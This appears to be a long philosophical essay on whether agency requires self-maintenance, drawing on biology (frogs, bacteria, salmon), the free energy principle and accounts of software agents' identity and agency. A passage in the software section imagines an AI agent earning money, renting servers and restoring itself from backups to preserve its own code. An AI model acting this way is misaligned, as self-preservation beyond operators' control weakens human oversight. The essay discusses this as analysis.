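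Alaskan wood frogs are a better case, because they can spend up to seven months frozen, with no heartbeat. Ashby gave pulse as an example of an essential variable, and an active frog would die if its heart stopped for that long. So no single lower limit on pulse applies throughout the frog's life.

A defender of fixed ranges could define the viability region by combinations of values. For a wood frog of this kind, the region would include "frozen with no pulse" and "warm with a pulse" but exclude "warm with no pulse". The region is still fixed, though it no longer consists of a separate range for each quantity. This definition works because these frogs all freeze and thaw in much the same way. It would fail if an organism acquired a way of surviving that its species had never had.

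Antibiotic resistance can change what an organism tolerates within its lifetime. Some resistance genes encode pumps that remove the drug without changing how much of it the cell's interior can tolerate. Others alter the part of the cell that the drug attacks. A bacterium that picks up a gene of the second kind from a neighbour can then survive an internal drug concentration that would have killed it earlier the same day. This is a real counterexample to the fixed-range reading. A defender of that reading could still appeal to limits so wide that no known organism exceeds them, but such limits would provide little information about any particular organism.

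The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem came to a related view from medicine in his 1943 thesis on the normal and the pathological. He saw health as the ability to set new norms when circumstances changed, whereas doctors tended to equate it with readings close to the average. A sick person, in his view, could live by only one norm and in a narrower range of conditions. For instance, a nanny may do her job well at low altitude and discover her low blood pressure only when the family takes her to the mountains.

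If he is right, an organism that can only defend its present limits is closer to illness than to health. But a patient who cannot set new norms is still alive, so the claim is about how well an organism is doing rather than whether it exists. It therefore does not refute premise 4, but it does imply that staying within fixed limits is a poor standard of success.

### History and the steady state

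In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) argue that the free energy principle, as it then stood, is incompatible with the enactive account of life. They argue that a system in a steady state cannot have the kind of history that living things have, in which events change the parameters, the constraints and even the list of variables, so that what can happen next depends on what has happened before. Examples of such histories include embryos developing, bodies acquiring immunity and people learning to drive.

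They also argue that adaptivity contradicts the steady state by definition. To turn back from the edge of its viability region, a system must change the conditions that were carrying it there, which changes how its state develops.

This argument does not hold for all regulation. Someone who gets hot begins to sweat, which changes how fast she loses heat, but she stops sweating once she has cooled down. If we count the rate of sweating as another variable, the whole cycle can have a steady distribution. Regulation conflicts with a steady state only when it leaves a lasting change, as learning does.

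Di Paolo and colleagues have a stronger argument when it comes to irreversible changes. They consider the reply that a whole life has a single steady distribution, made up of many smaller patterns among which the organism moves. That would require each activity to recur with a fixed probability, as if everything a person did were part of a routine. Learning to drive doesn't fit, because people don't regularly return to never having driven.

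One could defend the weaker claim that an organism is in a steady state much of the time, without assuming a fixed set of such states. Di Paolo and colleagues object that this doesn't explain the transitions between states or when the assumption applies. They compare it to the theory that the Earth is flat, which is a good approximation over short distances but gives no way to work out where it will fail. They don't claim to have proved that the two approaches are irreconcilable.

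Unlike Nave, they keep Maturana and Varela's view that an organism's organisation lasts as long as the organism lives. Their argument from history therefore counts against fixed distributions but not against the organisation reading of premise 4.

### Dropping the steady state

The objection from history applies to only one version of the free energy principle. Bogotá points out in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* that the newer version assigns probabilities to whole paths through time and doesn't assume a steady state.

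A child's growth shows how this can work. Let x be the child's height, f the expected rate of growth, and Γ the strength of the random fluctuations, as before. In the simplest case, the improbability of a path is

A = ∫ (dx/dt − f)² / (4Γ) dt

A is zero for a child who grows at exactly the expected rate, and it increases as growth departs from that rate. Suppose f is 6 cm a year and Γ is 0.5 cm² a year. If the child grows steadily by 8 cm in a year, A = 2² / (4 × 0.5) = 2 nats, which makes that path about seven times less likely than the expected one. Heights have no steady distribution here, because the child never returns to last year's height.

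The path version can therefore describe development, and f can vary with age. But a modeller still has to specify x and f. A bacterium's new gene may require a variable that wasn't in x, so Nave's objection still applies even if the objection about steady states doesn't.

The reply also doesn't support premise 4. In the older version of the principle, the distribution was the invariant. In the path version, only the rule f could be the invariant, and if f can change in any way over time, nothing has to stay the same. Friston's group can extend the principle to developing organisms only by removing the invariant that made it seem to support the survival argument.

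Bogotá claims less for the principle than some of its advocates do. It argues that a biologist should first use the idea of self-production to work out which processes make up the organism, and only then draw a Markov blanket in a model of it. On this view the principle describes how an organism behaves but does not explain what life is. If the organism changed, the biologist could presumably build a new model, but would have to use self-production, not the mathematics, to decide whether it was still the same organism.

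### Identity through rebuilding

If no lasting feature makes an organism the same one over time, its identity must depend on something else, which Nave looks for in how each stage of a life leads to the next. Philosophers call this relation genidentity, a term from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote about it in 1922. Two stages belong to the same thing if the later one developed from the earlier one in the right way.

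If a thing consists of certain lasting features, an observer can tell whether it is the same on two occasions without knowing what happened in between, but recognising a process as the same one requires following it. *Bohemian Rhapsody*, one of Nave's examples, changes style several times, and a listener who heard only two short extracts might not guess that they came from the same song.

For organisms, the right way to change is through self-construction. Nave relies on Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints, in which a cell's existing constraints direct the building of later ones, which may be somewhat different. Whether a state is viable depends on the organism's organisation at the time, so the viability region can change as the organism does.

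This lets Nave reject a weaker form of the free energy principle, under which an organism must keep finding *some* steady state but not always the same one. Many bacteria respond to starvation by forming endospores, tough dormant cells that can last for thousands of years. A spore is much steadier than a bacterium digesting lactose, but Nave would say that the active bacterium is doing better. An account based on self-construction can justify that judgement because the active cell is rebuilding itself, whereas an account based on steadiness alone cannot.

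An obvious reply is that self-construction is itself an invariant, because each stage of the bacterium's life builds the next however much else changes. Nave comes close to granting this, allowing that organisms may have lasting properties as long as those properties are not what makes an organism the particular one it is. Self-construction meets this condition because every organism shares it.

That is correct, but premise 4 requires only that something about the system stay the same, not that this feature distinguish one bacterium from another. Continuation doesn't distinguish individuals much better, since both daughters of a dividing bacterium continue the parent.

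Dormancy is a bigger problem for both sides. If metabolism in a spore or a frozen frog stops completely, self-construction stops too. Don Larson, who studies the frogs, describes them as "essentially dead" at the level of the organism. For some dormant animals, such as tardigrades, biologists aren't sure whether metabolism stops or only becomes too slow to detect.

Suppose it does stop, and the frog that thaws in spring is the one that froze in autumn. Then either the frog stopped existing for the winter and came back, or the arrangement of its frozen parts was enough to preserve it. The second seems more natural to me, but it means that an organism can last for months as a switched-off machine does. The frog's activity prepares it for the winter and repairs it afterwards, but does not maintain it in between. An advocate of the survival argument could reply that a frozen frog isn't acting,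 so the conclusion need apply only while an agent is active.

### Limits set by physics

Thermodynamics might seem to supply an invariant that no gene can change. If S is the entropy of an organism, roughly a measure of its disorder, then

dS/dt = P − E

P is the rate at which processes inside the organism produce entropy, and E is the net rate at which the organism passes entropy to its surroundings. By the second law of thermodynamics, P is never negative, so an active organism can avoid becoming more and more disordered only if it exports entropy as fast as it produces it. A resting adult who gives off 100 watts of heat from skin at about 33 °C exports roughly 0.3 joules per kelvin every second.

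The requirement to shed entropy is the same before and after a bacterium acquires a gene. But a candle flame and a hurricane must also shed entropy to keep their form, and a frozen frog produces hardly any, so it has little to shed. The law is constant because it concerns matter in general, so it doesn't identify anything that organisms in particular preserve.

Two of the four readings of premise 4, a fixed value and a fixed range, fail as general claims about organisms. A third, a fixed organisation, holds only in the abstract form of self-construction, which biologists can use to tell whether an active organism is present but not which one it is. The fourth, unbroken continuation, can explain why an organism remains the same one, provided that each active stage helps to build the next. Without that condition, a stone would also qualify. An investigator would therefore trace which parts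 rebuild which others rather than look for a quantity that never changes.

### Agency without open-endedness

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four conditions that earlier writers often ran together.

| Condition | What a system that meets it does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It regenerates the constraints that make it up, while matter passes through it |
| Goal-directedness | It maintains itself in ways that favour its remaining viable |
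| Agency | It adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | It rebuilds the variables, measurements, means of action and norms that define its future viability |

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's formal diagram of how a cell makes and assembles its parts. They add time to it, because constraints act, decay and are renewed at different speeds. They then delete particular relations and examine which capacities remain. The result is a partial order, in which some kinds of organisation include others and some pairs cannot be ranked. They warn against reading this order as a sequence of evolutionary stages.

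The model still uses probabilities, but instead of following a fixed distribution, they depend on the system's context, material and past interactions. Markov blankets and active inference become tools that scientists can use once they know the system's organisation.

Nave's bacterium is open-ended in their sense, or at least a step toward being so, because its new gene changes what counts as food. But open-endedness is a stronger condition than agency in this scheme, since a system could anticipate and avoid dangers while the variables that define its viability stayed the same throughout its life.

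If López-Díaz and Gershenson are right to separate the two, Nave's argument shows only that some agents can outgrow their fixed limits, not that every agent lacks them. Fixed limits in an unfamiliar system would then be no evidence against its being an agent. If the system is open-ended, an investigator would have to keep checking those limits, since a dose that would have killed a bacterium's ancestors hours earlier may be harmless to it.

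## What a software agent must keep constant, if anything

An organism can stay alive while almost everything about it changes, whereas a program on a disk will be bit-for-bit identical in ten years if the disk survives. Software therefore easily meets the strictest reading of premise 4, which requires a fixed value. It is harder to say whether a software agent must keep anything fixed, and whether it does so by its own activity.

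A language-model agent combines a model with a surrounding program, called the harness. The model takes in text and produces more text, using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that come from training and normally stay the same in use. The harness sends the model its text, carries out the commands it writes, and keeps notes and records in files. The text the model receives at a given step is its context. The model itself retains nothing from one task to the next, so the harness has to put anything the agent should remember back into the context. *Transforming Agency* compares this with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

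Operators can do things to such an agent that nobody can do to a bacterium.

| Operation | What carries over | What is lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Everything in storage | The activity stops |
| Restoring from a backup | The code, and the memory as it was at the time of the backup | Whatever the agent has recorded since |
| Copying | The code, weights and memory | There are now two of them |
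| Moving to another machine | The code, weights and memory | The hardware |
| Retraining | The harness and the stored memory | The weights |
| Rewriting its own code | Whatever the new version keeps | Whatever it replaces |

### Hardware

A computer has tolerances in Ashby's sense, because its processor fails outside certain temperature and voltage limits. Many processors slow themselves down when they get too hot, which is a simple form of homeostasis. But these limits apply to the machine, and an agent can move to a different one. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, and its identity record and memory arrived intact.

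Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that the same program can run on different machines. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, contrasts this with a cell, where the enzymes that read the genes are themselves products of the genes. These enzymes must also fold into shape before they work, and their folding depends on the chemistry of the whole cell, which the genes do not specify. The cell's "software" therefore can't be taken out and run elsewhere.

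A software agent needs some working computer to run on, but the computer does not depend on the agent. As Barandiaran and Almendros point out in *Transforming Agency*, the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, and even when it is processing nothing. By Montévil and Mossio's test, the computer is part of the agent's environment, like the flask that holds a bacterium's broth.

### Code and weights

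A model's weights are the best example of a fixed value. Operators keep them fixed by storing several copies and checking the copies for errors. Engineers often round the weights to save memory, and the model still works, but there is no agreed point at which changing them would make it a different model.

Retraining changes the weights more deeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, as one of the main obstacles to continual learning. A badly retrained model may be useless for its old job, but the harness will still run it.

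Even replacing the model does not necessarily end the agent. When Zhao and Zhao switched their agent from a GPT model to a Claude model and changed the harness at the same time, it kept its identity record, its memory, its own code and the identifiers of 22 past tasks. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that an agent keeps most of what it has stored about itself when its model changes, but may use it differently. Zhao and Zhao claim only that the records are continuous, not that the agent behaves as it did before. Someone who identifies an agent with its character could reasonably say that Zhao and Zhao replaced the agent.

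Suppose an agent rewrites its own code, replacing a random 1% of its lines in each new version. After 300 versions, only about 5% of the original lines remain. No particular line has to last, but each version has written the next, so the agent comes close to the kind of continuation that Nave finds in organisms. Rewriting may improve the agent, but the agent doesn't need it to keep existing. A bacterium that stops rebuilding itself decays, whereas if the agent had stopped at version 40, that version would still exist.

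*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design in which the language model can read a record of the agent's identity, permissions and history but has no authority to change it. The agent should still be able to report its identity correctly after a restart, an upgrade or a change of model. This record is an invariant, but it stays constant because the agent cannot change it, whereas the survival argument concerns what an agent keeps constant by its own activity.

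### Memory

An agent helps to write its own memory, so its activity shapes that memory more than it shapes the hardware or weights. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents depend on a single memory store for their identity, while a person's identity can survive brain damage because it has several supports. A person with amnesia still has the same body and many of the same habits, whereas an agent with its memory wiped may be indistinguishable from a new installation.

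A useful memory has to change, so it cannot be a fixed value. Zhao and Zhao require only that each later memory continue from the earlier one and that nothing silently reset it. Restoring a backup is a hard case for this requirement. If an operator restores Monday's backup on Friday, the resulting agent continues Monday's agent but not Thursday's. Given the same stored data, one could say either that the agent has forgotten three days or that Thursday's agent has gone and a new one has branched off from Monday's.

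### The goal

An agent's goal may lie in its written instructions, in tendencies it acquired in training, or in both. An operator can change the written part by editing a sentence, so an agent that sorts invoices in the morning can plan a conference in the afternoon with the same weights, code and memory. A written goal has no tolerance range it must stay within, because no change to it stops the system from running.

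One could instead define an agent by its goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability, defines an agent in the full sense as whatever has a coherent set of goals, and this may include more than the model's weights. On this definition, a complete change of goals would presumably produce a new agent. The goals are then an invariant by definition, but an investigator can't learn from the definition who or what keeps them constant.

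The same work points out that a goal may refer to the agent that has it. Suppose two copies of an agent have the goal "that I finish the report". If one copy finishes, the other has still failed. The instruction is the same in both, but a different outcome satisfies it for each copy, so even an exact copy may not preserve the goal.

### The running instance

An instance is one run of a program. Pausing it is a little like freezing a wood frog, except that the program does nothing to prepare or recover, because other software saves and reloads the program's state. Many language-model agents are paused much of the time, since the model computes nothing between messages.

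Copying is harder to accommodate. Both copies have the same memories and identifier, so neither can prove it is the original. Zhao and Zhao solve this with a kind of permit. Before a move, the old instance stops work and the system raises a counter. The new instance starts with the higher number, and the agent's software rejects commands that carry the old number.

They tested this in five supervised round trips between two different systems, and the agent finished its task each time. In a further trial, they killed a worker process mid-task. A replacement continued from the saved checkpoint, and the software rejected a reply to the dead worker's request. The scheme works only among programs that respect the permit, and it doesn't stop a stolen copy that has its own working passwords.

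Which copy counts as the agent therefore depends on a right to continue, which people grant under Zhao and Zhao's design. People also decide when to deploy the agent and whether to change its identity record, unless they delegate those decisions.

### Is there a stable agent to identify?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents have an "identity crisis". They set four conditions for being an agent at all:

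- An observer can tell the agent apart from its environment.
- It remains the same agent during a session.
- It remains the same agent from one session to another.
- Its actions and descriptions of it do not contradict one another.

They trace the problem to the underlying model. It keeps no state between queries, its choice of words is partly random, a small change of wording can greatly alter its output, and it interacts with the world only through text. They think adding a memory doesn't solve this, because the model receives the memory as more text and can still contradict it. Two agents can also share a memory store, and one agent can switch between several.

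A follow-up paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026), distinguishes what an agent has in storage from what is active when it decides. Suppose an agent's identity consists of a name, a role and a rule about privacy. If the context contains the name at one step, the role at the next and the rule at a third, the agent can correctly answer a question about each, but all three never guide its actions at the same step. A test with a separate question for each would not detect this problem.

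A real agent failed in a related way in February 2026. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an always-on assistant, built on a Claude model, with the persona "Paul", that ran scheduled checks. It answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could message its user. A fault in the harness caused this. The harness supplied the description of Paul when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The agent's context still contained the conversation in which it had spoken as Paul.

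Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. Without the description, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the harness supplied it at every turn. In a further test, restoring the missing description brought back the persona in all ten sessions. Contradicting the agent brought back normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even then the apparent recovery could be misleading. In a larger repeat, 17 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered identified themselves as Claude rather than Paul when asked who was speaking.

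The persona could partly sustain itself. If the agent had just had a rich conversation with a person, it was still Paul on the next turn without the description in all 20 sessions. Each reply in Paul's voice becomes part of the context and makes another such reply more likely. But when a single automatic check came first, the agent did not stay Paul in any of the ten sessions. The agents usually fell back on the identity they had from training, and it took the harness to bring Paul back reliably. The experiments covered one model and one persona, so other agents may keep their personas better.

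These results support Perrier and Bennett's claim that storing an identity is not enough, but their broader conclusion is too strong. Varied answers don't by themselves show that an agent lacks a stable identity, since people also contradict themselves. Perrier and Bennett reply that a person persists regardless of how others describe her, and that a corporation persists because of reliable legal practices. But the corporate example supports their opponents, because if outsiders can give a corporation a stable identity, records and permits like Zhao and Zhao's could do the same for software.

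### The case against agency

Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent cannot have an identity that outsiders maintain. In *Transforming Agency*, first released in 2024 and since revised, they apply the 2009 definition of agency to language models. They find that a model has no individuality, because people make and maintain it and its own activity doesn't affect it. It has no norm of its own, because it is not at risk of decay and its training measures error by a standard that others chose. It partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, because although a prompt starts it, its output feeds back into its input and influences what it does next.

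Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model's output "purpose-structured" because the model learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. They say that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, these features extend from the finished text to the procedure that leads to it. Each step a model writes also changes how it continues, which makes it less like a system following a fixed course. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that the model acts with a purpose, because it has no concern for whether it succeeds.

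Parts of this analysis no longer fit the agents of 2026. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but coding agents now routinely test their own work and fix the faults they find. Paul's harness woke it on a schedule, without waiting for its user. And once an agent writes its own memory or code, its activity clearly affects the agent itself. But their main point still holds. An agent that fixes a bug in a customer's program isn't repairing itself, and would last just as long if it left the bug alone.

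Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. An organism's first goal is to keep producing itself, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm doesn't produce itself. People supply its instructions, data and computer, so its goals always come from outside and it acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, and that researchers have written programs whose operations redefine their own rules. But in Jaeger's view, a simulated cell is still isolated from the physical world in a way that a real cell is not.

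Software can contain a loop similar to the one Jaeger describes in cells. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into instructions for a processor, can compile its own source code. An agent that rewrites its harness changes some of the instructions that Jaeger treats as fixed. But neither makes the processor it runs on, so Jaeger is right that the loop doesn't extend to the hardware.

Jaeger also used the argument to predict that algorithms could not cope with ambiguity or use common sense. This prediction has held up badly, since language-model agents now handle vague requests and everyday knowledge well enough to do a great deal of paid work. A lack of self-production may bear on whose goals a system pursues, but it does not seem to limit the system's abilities in these ways.

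Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, allow that a language model has an internal organisation that constrains its behaviour. They argue that it is not an agent, because that organisation serves an objective that designers set, whereas a bacterium's serves to maintain the bacterium. One of their examples is less helpful to their argument. *E. coli* prepares for a lack of oxygen when the temperature rises, and when experimenters reversed the usual link between the two, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response. That change resembles training in that it took place over generations, through selection by an environment the bacteria had not chosen.

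### Machines that maintain themselves

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that ordinary engineering could produce a self-maintaining machine. He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. It orders replacements for worn parts, checks that they are compatible and installs them. If one of its three processors is faulty, it can eject it and run on the other two until a new one arrives.

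Suppose each processor independently has a 1% chance of failing in any week, the robot can run on just one of its three, and it replaces failed processors at the end of each week. It would stop only if all three failed in the same week, a one-in-a-million chance, so it would last about 19,000 years on average if nothing else broke. If it stopped ordering processors, it would last about three and a half years. Its existence would therefore depend on what it did, as premise 3 requires.

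One objection is that a factory makes the robot's parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also need vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Some vitamins, such as biotin, support this reply because cells use them almost unchanged as working parts of enzymes. Organisms also depend on surroundings they did not make, including sunlight and, for animals, the oxygen that plants release. The difference between a person, who makes most of her working parts, and the robot, which makes very few, is one of degree.

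Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a desktop computer may already be minimally autopoietic is weaker. The computer draws power, checks itself for errors and repels viruses, and he adds that it sometimes causes its owner to install new parts. But this last point doesn't distinguish a computer from a broken chair, which also causes its owner to mend it.

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, asks what it would take to build a machine with "self-concern", meaning a tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. Sims finds three features that living things need for this:

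- They control how they take in energy and use it to rebuild themselves.
- Their surfaces carry information about the world and about their own condition. Pressure on a cell's membrane, for example, is both a fact about the surroundings and a threat to the cell.
- Their parts share a common fate with the whole, since each helps to maintain the organism and depends on it to survive.

Sims points out that a machine that doesn't wear out doesn't need to produce itself. Engineers who wanted a machine to have self-concern would therefore have to give up some of the durability they normally aim for. Sims suggests soft materials that stretch, tear and register damage, and robots that get their electricity from living bacteria. Such a robot would have to find food for the bacteria, so each would depend on the other. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, wants engineering standards to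 forbid machines that capture their own energy, regarding them as more dangerous than very intelligent ones.

A typical language-model agent in a data centre has none of Sims's three features. Other systems supply its power, its inputs are mostly about its task rather than its own condition, and its parts don't share its fate. Deleting the agent leaves the server intact, and if the server fails, the agent can still run elsewhere from a copy.

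Yet an agent could come closer to maintaining itself without having a body. Suppose it earned money by answering questions, used the money to rent several servers, kept backups on them and restored itself when one failed. If its income stopped, the hosting companies would delete its files. By earning money and keeping backups, the agent would be preserving its own code and memory. It would depend on the hosting companies as people who buy food depend on farmers. So software could itself preserve an invariant.

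Typical software agents have invariants, and their weights stay constant more exactly than anything in an organism. But operators, backup systems and harnesses do nearly all the work of preserving these invariants. The agents contribute by writing some of their own memory, and would usually go on existing if they stopped doing so. Anyone who counts these systems as agents must therefore reject the survival argument's conclusion and at least one of its premises, most plausibly the claim that a goal can be a system's own only if the system has something at stake.

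## Goals without a need to survive

If premises 2 and 3 of the survival argument are true, winning is not a chess program's own goal, however well it plays. Some philosophers start instead from what such programs can do and define agency without mentioning survival.

### Learning to act for later rewards

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks why machine-learning researchers call some of their systems agents and not others. The philosopher Fred Dretske had explained action in terms of learning. For example, a bird may learn to eat red pellets because a certain state of its visual system correlates with red pellets and eating them has good results. That state then comes to cause the pecking, which Dretske counts as an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same condition without pursuing any goal. It develops an internal pattern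 that correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern comes to cause the answer "panda".

AlexNet was trained with supervised learning. For each picture, the training program compared AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights to make that label more likely. The answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward instead of the correct answer, and each action also affects the situation it faces next. To do well over a whole episode, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

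DQN, a program that reached human-level play on Atari video games in 2015, did this by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards.

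Suppose a system playing a game can either pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door to a room with a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. The first time it opens the door, it earns nothing, and its estimate for the door stays at 0. It then opens the chest, and its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The second time it opens the door, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. This is more than the coin's 1 point, so the system now ranks the door above the coin, even though opening the door has never itself earned any points.

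Butlin defines agency in terms of sensitivity to instrumental value. An agent responds differently to different inputs, at least partly because it has learned to. The process that shaped its responses must use information about how the agent's outputs affect its later inputs, and the function of that process must be to increase some kind of feedback over an episode. DQN meets this definition even if losing a game never puts it at risk.

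The definition excludes several systems that come close:

- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces.
- A robot that follows its programmer's efficient route through a maze is not an agent, because it has learned nothing.
- A program that learns by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move is not an agent either. Instrumental value shaped the original's behaviour, but the copy learned only to match it.

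A system stays an agent after its engineers switch off its learning, because what it learned earlier still explains what it does.

For Butlin, whether a chess program is an agent therefore depends on how it came to play as it does. If it searches ahead using rules and piece values that programmers wrote, it is only planning, which he denies is enough for agency. If it learned from rewards for winning, it is an agent, even if both programs choose the same moves. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways as the criterion, which the program with hand-written rules seems to meet.

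Butlin also denied in 2022 that foundation models for language, which learn by predicting the next word of existing texts, are agents. During training, the model's guess doesn't change the text that follows, so the model cannot learn to choose one word for the sake of later ones. But developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the reward often depends mainly on the final answer (Chin 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Each step the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. This training resembles Monte Carlo control, a method that credits each action with all the reward that followed it, and that Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. By the same standard, a language model that learned to work through long tasks in this way is an agent.

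Butlin did not test the definition on organisms, but wrote that classing most animals as agents and most other organisms as non-agents would count in its favour. DQN would then qualify as an agent but a bacterium probably would not, although a bacterium is the clearest example of an agent under the 2009 definition.

### Agency by degrees

Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a single test leaves out too much, and describes agency along five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a chess program with hand-written rules and to a language-model agent with tools and memory.

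| Dimension | What it takes | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, so that naming the goal helps to predict the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Little: someone starts each game | Some, if it runs without waiting for prompts |
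| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person to carry out its outputs | Little: it moves pieces on a screen | A good deal, through the software it controls |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer or shorter periods | No: programmers built it in | Yes, if reinforcement learning shaped it |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons | No | Disputed |

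Dung attributes a minimal degree of goal-directedness to chess engines, but denies that ChatGPT had any autonomy at the time, because it acted only when prompted. Language models that could only produce text also lacked efficacy. Many systems now use tools and run on schedules, which changes both verdicts for them.

Dung takes only the first dimension to be necessary for agency and, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, interprets it this way: a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. "Autonomy" here means working without someone's intervention, not self-production, so a system could score highly on all five dimensions without doing anything to preserve itself.

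Butlin and Dung disagree about the last dimension, acting for reasons. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a learner acts for reasons if it searches ahead using a model of its environment. Dung replies that searching ahead is only a more advanced form of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons may also require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them.

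Dung's scheme is useful for comparing systems, but it cannot show whether premise 3 is true, because Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are possible. Dung argues that an account that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept every entry in the table and still deny that the chess program's goal is its own.

### What makes a goal a system's own?

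Butlin's answer to that question competes with premise 2. It builds on the selected-effects theory of biological function, according to which the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. This history sets a standard that each heart can fail to meet. Learning can also set such a standard, since training keeps the weights that have good effects and changes those that don't.

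Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in tracing functions to natural selection and learning from feedback, which can build complex features that reliably bring about certain results. Something can last because of its effects without having a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Having a function is also not enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function without being an agent. A whole system gets a goal when it learns from both its rewards and the situations its actions lead to, in a way that tends to increase its rewards.

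This view implies that a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first, because it would have no history of learning. Butlin accepts this result. Dung wants an account of agency that is neutral about origins, but also holds that planning counts towards agency only if the system learned it, so the account still depends partly on history. Copied software avoids the problem because the copy's weights come from the same training as the original's.

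A defender of the survival argument will object that the programmer chose the reward. But no organism chose what natural selection would favour in its ancestors, so the programmer's choice is not a sufficient reason to deny the program a goal unless animals also lack goals of their own. The defender can reply that animals have something at stake and programs don't, but that reply relies on premise 3.

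Learning systems can also satisfy premise 2 without satisfying premise 3. While DQN is learning, failure makes a difference to DQN itself, because it changes the weights and so what DQN will do next, but DQN's existence is never in danger. To exclude this case, a defender has to say that failure must be *bad* for the system, and then explain why only a threat to its existence could be bad for it. Once engineers have fixed the weights, failure no longer changes anything in DQN. Butlin still counts it as an agent, so at that point the account conflicts with premise 2 as well.

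### A salmon that dies after spawning

On a strong reading, Premise 3 requires that success in each goal affect the system's survival. On a weak reading, it requires only that the system's survival depend on its activity in general, whatever its current goal.

Pacific salmon are a problem for the strong reading. They stop feeding when they return from the sea to their rivers, live on their reserves while they swim upstream, and die soon after spawning. A fish that reaches the river but fails to spawn also dies, so spawning does not keep the fish alive.

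One reply is that the lineage survives. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) developed a similar idea in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* to solve a problem about the functions of body parts. They held that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation that maintains it. Sperm seems to be a counterexample, since it does nothing to maintain the animal that makes it. Earlier writers proposed that sperm helps to maintain the species, but the philosopher Craig Delancey objected that a species lacks the clear boundaries and stable form of a self-maintaining system.

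Saborido and colleagues treat parent and offspring as stages of one self-maintaining organisation. An animal's materials and shape change, but its earlier and later stages belong to one system because each passes its organisation to the next through a material connection. Reproduction meets the same condition, since parts of the parents become parts of the offspring. They say the choice between studying the parent alone and studying it together with its young is "only a question of 'zooming'".

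In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez respond that this is the selected-effects theory under another name. A donkey's sperm would have its function because earlier sperm helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce. They add that no single portion of sperm can both maintain the larger system and exist because it did so, so the function would have to belong to all the sperm in the lineage together, which they find outlandish.

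In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) deny that the larger system is the lineage. They describe closure as a pattern of mutual dependence that biologists identify by leaving time out of the description. Even within one body, the heart sustains the lungs, which later sustain the heart, so the dependence is mutual only if the earlier and later hearts are treated as the same. They think biologists can similarly treat a parent's organs and its offspring's as the same.

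This may be enough to defend the claim that sperm has a function, but not the strong reading of premise 3. The agent that swims upstream is the fish, and the premise requires a difference to the fish's own existence. A salmon that never spawns has failed, but it has no offspring with which to form a larger system.

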